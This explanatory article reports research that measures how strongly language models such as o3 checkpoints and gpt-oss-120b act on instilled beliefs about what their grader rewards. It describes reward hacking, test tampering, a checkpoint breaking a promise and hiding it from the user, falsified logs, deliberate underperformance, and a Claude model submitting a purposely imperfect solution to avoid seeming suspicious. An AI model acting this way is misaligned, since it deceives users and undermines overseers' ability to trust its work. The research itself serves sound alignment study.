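gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (share of comprehensions when the preferences are reversed)

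A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model following those preferences, so the model can't simply copy behavior from them.

The researchers added the second party because of a problem in their early experiments, which instilled a preference for only one party at a time. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and used comprehensions. A model that tries to please users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Setting users' preferences against the grader's rules out that explanation for following the grader.

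For most comparisons, the researchers measured the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely one option is than the other, so that they could average over features that start from very different rates. A rise from 90% to 99% counts the same as a rise from 50% to about 92%, because both multiply the odds by 11.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. Results for the version trained to please users were less clear, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute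 this to that version's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training did move it towards users.

### Why not state the preference in the prompt?

As a simpler alternative to finetuning on thousands of documents, Højmark and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt which option the grader preferred and which the other party preferred. When they instructed a model to please one party above all others, its code followed that party's stated preference.

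Both early and late versions of o3 moved towards the grader, but which moved more depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared, so these results are not a reliable way to compare stages of training. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, moved towards the grader by 40 points against users and 19 points against leadership when the preferences appeared in the user's message. After the researchers added a short label that tends to make models think about being tested, it moved away from the grader by 5 and 9 points, respectively.

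Some of the models' written reasoning suggests why. A model sometimes took the stated conflict for a test of whether it would put its score first, and deliberately sided with the other party. Such clear cases were rare in o3, whose reasoning more often covered so many theories about the test that the researchers couldn't tell what had determined the answer. The late version of o3 was also worse at following instructions generally, which would weaken its response to any stated preference. Instilling beliefs by finetuning avoids the obvious cue in the prompt, though a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

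### How o3 changed during training

o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. None had received safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used.

The researchers instilled preferences about three coding choices: loops or comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two styles of handling errors. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. That required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, which they ran on 14 sets of coding tasks.

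On average, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties grew during training. For each party, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little, so o3 had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

Results vary a good deal around the average. The table gives the probability that the gap grew on the four original task sets. A value below 0.5 means the gap more likely shrank.

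| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after making a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The other ten sets placed the coding in situations that tempt a model to misbehave, though the researchers scored only its coding style. Of the 30 comparisons with the grader on those tasks, 20 gave a probability above 0.95. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the growth was weaker on some tasks. Those tasks may have prompted less thought about grading or been less likely to bring the documents to mind.

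### The promise experiment

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its assignment only by breaking that promise.

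| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. Each figure comes from a single finetuned model and about 300 runs. In a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid a penalty, the belief's effect was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

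The late checkpoint sometimes made the choice explicitly. In one run that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, considered how the grader would probably score the task, and broke the promise without telling the user.

A model that relies on its beliefs about the grader can be honest or dishonest, depending on what it thinks the grader rewards. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that belief would conclude that training had made it more trustworthy.

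### Models trained to exploit their tests

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It can be a simple habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, or come from a more general pursuit of whatever is rewarded. As an independent check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests.

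This training raised the mean gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. These figures are averages over the three other parties and cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. On other tasks, the gaps were also generally larger after the training, with exceptions for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task. Redwood's researchers had already formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

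After the training, gpt-oss-120b's choice of loops and quotation marks became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, even though the documents about coding style never mentioned tampering with tests. Learning only a trick for passing tests would not obviously explain this change, which suggests that rewarding one kind of exploit taught the model to rely on the grader more broadly.

### Other explanations for the rise in o3

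Better knowledge of the documents doesn't seem to explain the growing gap, since all four checkpoints answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked directly about the grader's preferences. The gap also grew among runs with reasoning of similar length, even though later checkpoints wrote longer reasoning on some tasks and so had more opportunity to remember the documents. It grew in raw percentages as well as in log-odds, and the late checkpoint didn't find documents about the grader noticeably more believable than the rest.

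A harder problem is that later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only runs where the model's reasoning correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The gap still grew against each party, with a probability of at least 0.997 that it did so. But on each of the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs.

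The filter also doesn't require the model to recall both sides. In their reasoning, the checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's, which they mentioned far more. Many of the remaining runs may therefore come from a model that recalled only what the grader wanted, instead of weighing that against what users wanted and choosing the grader. Reward-seeking could itself cause this, since each version of gpt-oss-120b best recalled the preferences of the party that the researchers had trained it to please. But failing to recall what users want is a different fault from overriding it, and might have a different remedy.

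Coding may also be a special case, because a code grader is more closely associated with coding style than a company's executives are. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but have not done so. The honesty results make it less likely that this association explains everything.

Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and that finetuning may have changed the models in ways other than the intended belief. They needed many attempts to make the method work, so a failure to find a gap in a new model might be due to a poor set of documents. The evidence that the late checkpoint relied more on its grader than the early one is good for these tasks but much weaker for longer work or other models.

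### A strong response to beliefs does not reveal the default belief

The experiment measures how much a model's behavior changes when a belief changes, but not what the model believed beforehand. For example, of two models that write medical answers, one might assume by default that the one-minute labeler is grading, and the other that the physician is. The table shows how often each would submit an answer without checking its reading of a study.

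| Default assumption | Before any documents | After documents describing a lenient grader | After documents describing a strict grader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute labeler | 80% | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Physician | 10% | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The gap is the same for both models, even though one assumes a lenient grader and the other a strict one. Similarly, o3's late checkpoint followed whichever belief the researchers had instilled. That doesn't show which grader it assumes when nobody has instilled a belief, or whether that grader is lenient.

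The "before" column would reveal what a checkpoint already believed about the grader if the documents changed nothing else. In the promise experiment, however, both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest, regardless of who the documents said valued it. If so, the late checkpoint's 87% after reading that the grader rewards completion combines a push towards honesty with a push towards completion. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before finetuning, but that match could be a coincidence rather than a sign that it already believed the grader rewards completion.

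A researcher could separate these effects with a third copy of the model, finetuned on documents that discuss honesty just as much but attribute no preference to the grader. If the third copy behaved like the copy that believed the grader was lenient, that would be evidence of a lenient default.

### The graders that models describe

Models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of what they assume. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario a task presents. Metagaming became more common during training, in both capability tests and alignment tests. In one alignment test, it increased even though the reasoning stayed about the same length.

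The graders in this reasoning varied in strictness. In one test, the late checkpoint reasoned that hidden tests might examine its work after it submitted it. In another, it considered secretly using code for a calculation it had been told to do without code, then decided against it because someone might be monitoring. It also speculated that a scorer might check only for certain keywords, or for whether a story sounded believable, and such a scorer would accept a lot of false but plausible text. Sometimes its reasoning changed within a single run. In a test where it could give a safety board different answers from those it had given privately, it first reasoned that nobody could check, then that a hidden evaluation might compare the two.

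Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in this last test, the model considered an increasingly wide range of theories about what was being rewarded. Its rate of misbehavior rose and fell but ended close to where it began. They also warn that a model can recognize a test of its alignment and still misjudge the grader, for instance by concluding that it should obey a dangerous instruction. So thinking more about the grader doesn't necessarily give a model an accurate picture of it, regardless of what the reward favors.

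*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3 also came to favor hints about reward over direct instructions as training continued. In a similar test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. Because the prompt included this hint, the result is little evidence of what the model assumes about the grader without one.

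Safety training changed the reasoning unevenly. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before and after | Misbehavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Attempting an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |

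Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model improved on the first test because its motives got better or because it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use, where they confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

Evidence from other developers supports the same conclusion, but it is also mostly about awareness. Højmark and colleagues summarize several system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would probably check and adapted their work to it. Monitoring of the model's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for tasks that were easier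 and harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, which suggests the representation had helped it earn reward.

In another case, a Claude Mythos model obtained answers it was not supposed to see, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. It acted as if its checker would notice results that looked too good but miss cheating that looked ordinary.

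In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the OpenAI and Apollo researchers caution that the findings about Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 concern awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking. The findings also don't give rates of leniency. To measure a rate, a researcher could show a model flawed answers, have it predict the score for each, and compare its predictions with the real grader's scores. If the model expected the grader to approve 40% of the flawed answers and the grader approved 20%, the model would be overestimating the grader's leniency.

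### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a model's behavior but doesn't necessarily become something the model pursues. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, which may not include any thought of reward. For example, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which earned the reward in training and required no concept of the coin's value or of a grader.

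Under this view, a model whose medical answers the physician grades might learn to reread each study before citing it. It would keep this habit when it analyzed raw trial data, even though she couldn't detect a mistake there. A model that had learned to predict what she would notice might skip the check. Both models would earn the same reward on every answer she could judge.

Højmark and colleagues accept this distinction and define a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. Their experiment is a partial reply to Turner, because a fixed habit of keeping promises or using loops would not reverse when two models differed only in who preferred what. They also argue that continued training should favor reward-seeking, since working out what the grader rewards succeeds on more kinds of task than a habit such as rereading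 studies.

The results don't refute Turner, who was arguing about what reward need not produce. The early checkpoint had also received reward, yet its honesty depended much less on the grader. Kimi K2.5 also changed far less than gpt-oss-120b under similar training. Some of a model's behaviors can follow its beliefs about the grader while others are habits. Even a model that follows its grader closely might have a motive other than valuing reward for its own sake, such as avoiding modification, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives.

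For an overseer, the difference matters most on answers that no labeler can check. Suppose a developer rewards a model for matching the physician's verdicts, then asks it what a much better judge would say about an analysis of raw trial data. A model that had learned to test whether the data support the conclusion could do the same here and give a faithful verdict. A reward-seeking model's verdict would depend on who it expected to score the reply. It would approve whatever the physician couldn't fault if it expected her, but try to give the right answer if it expected someone who already knew it. The o3 checkpoints wrote code and reports rather than judging them, so the experiments don't show which of these a trained judge would do.
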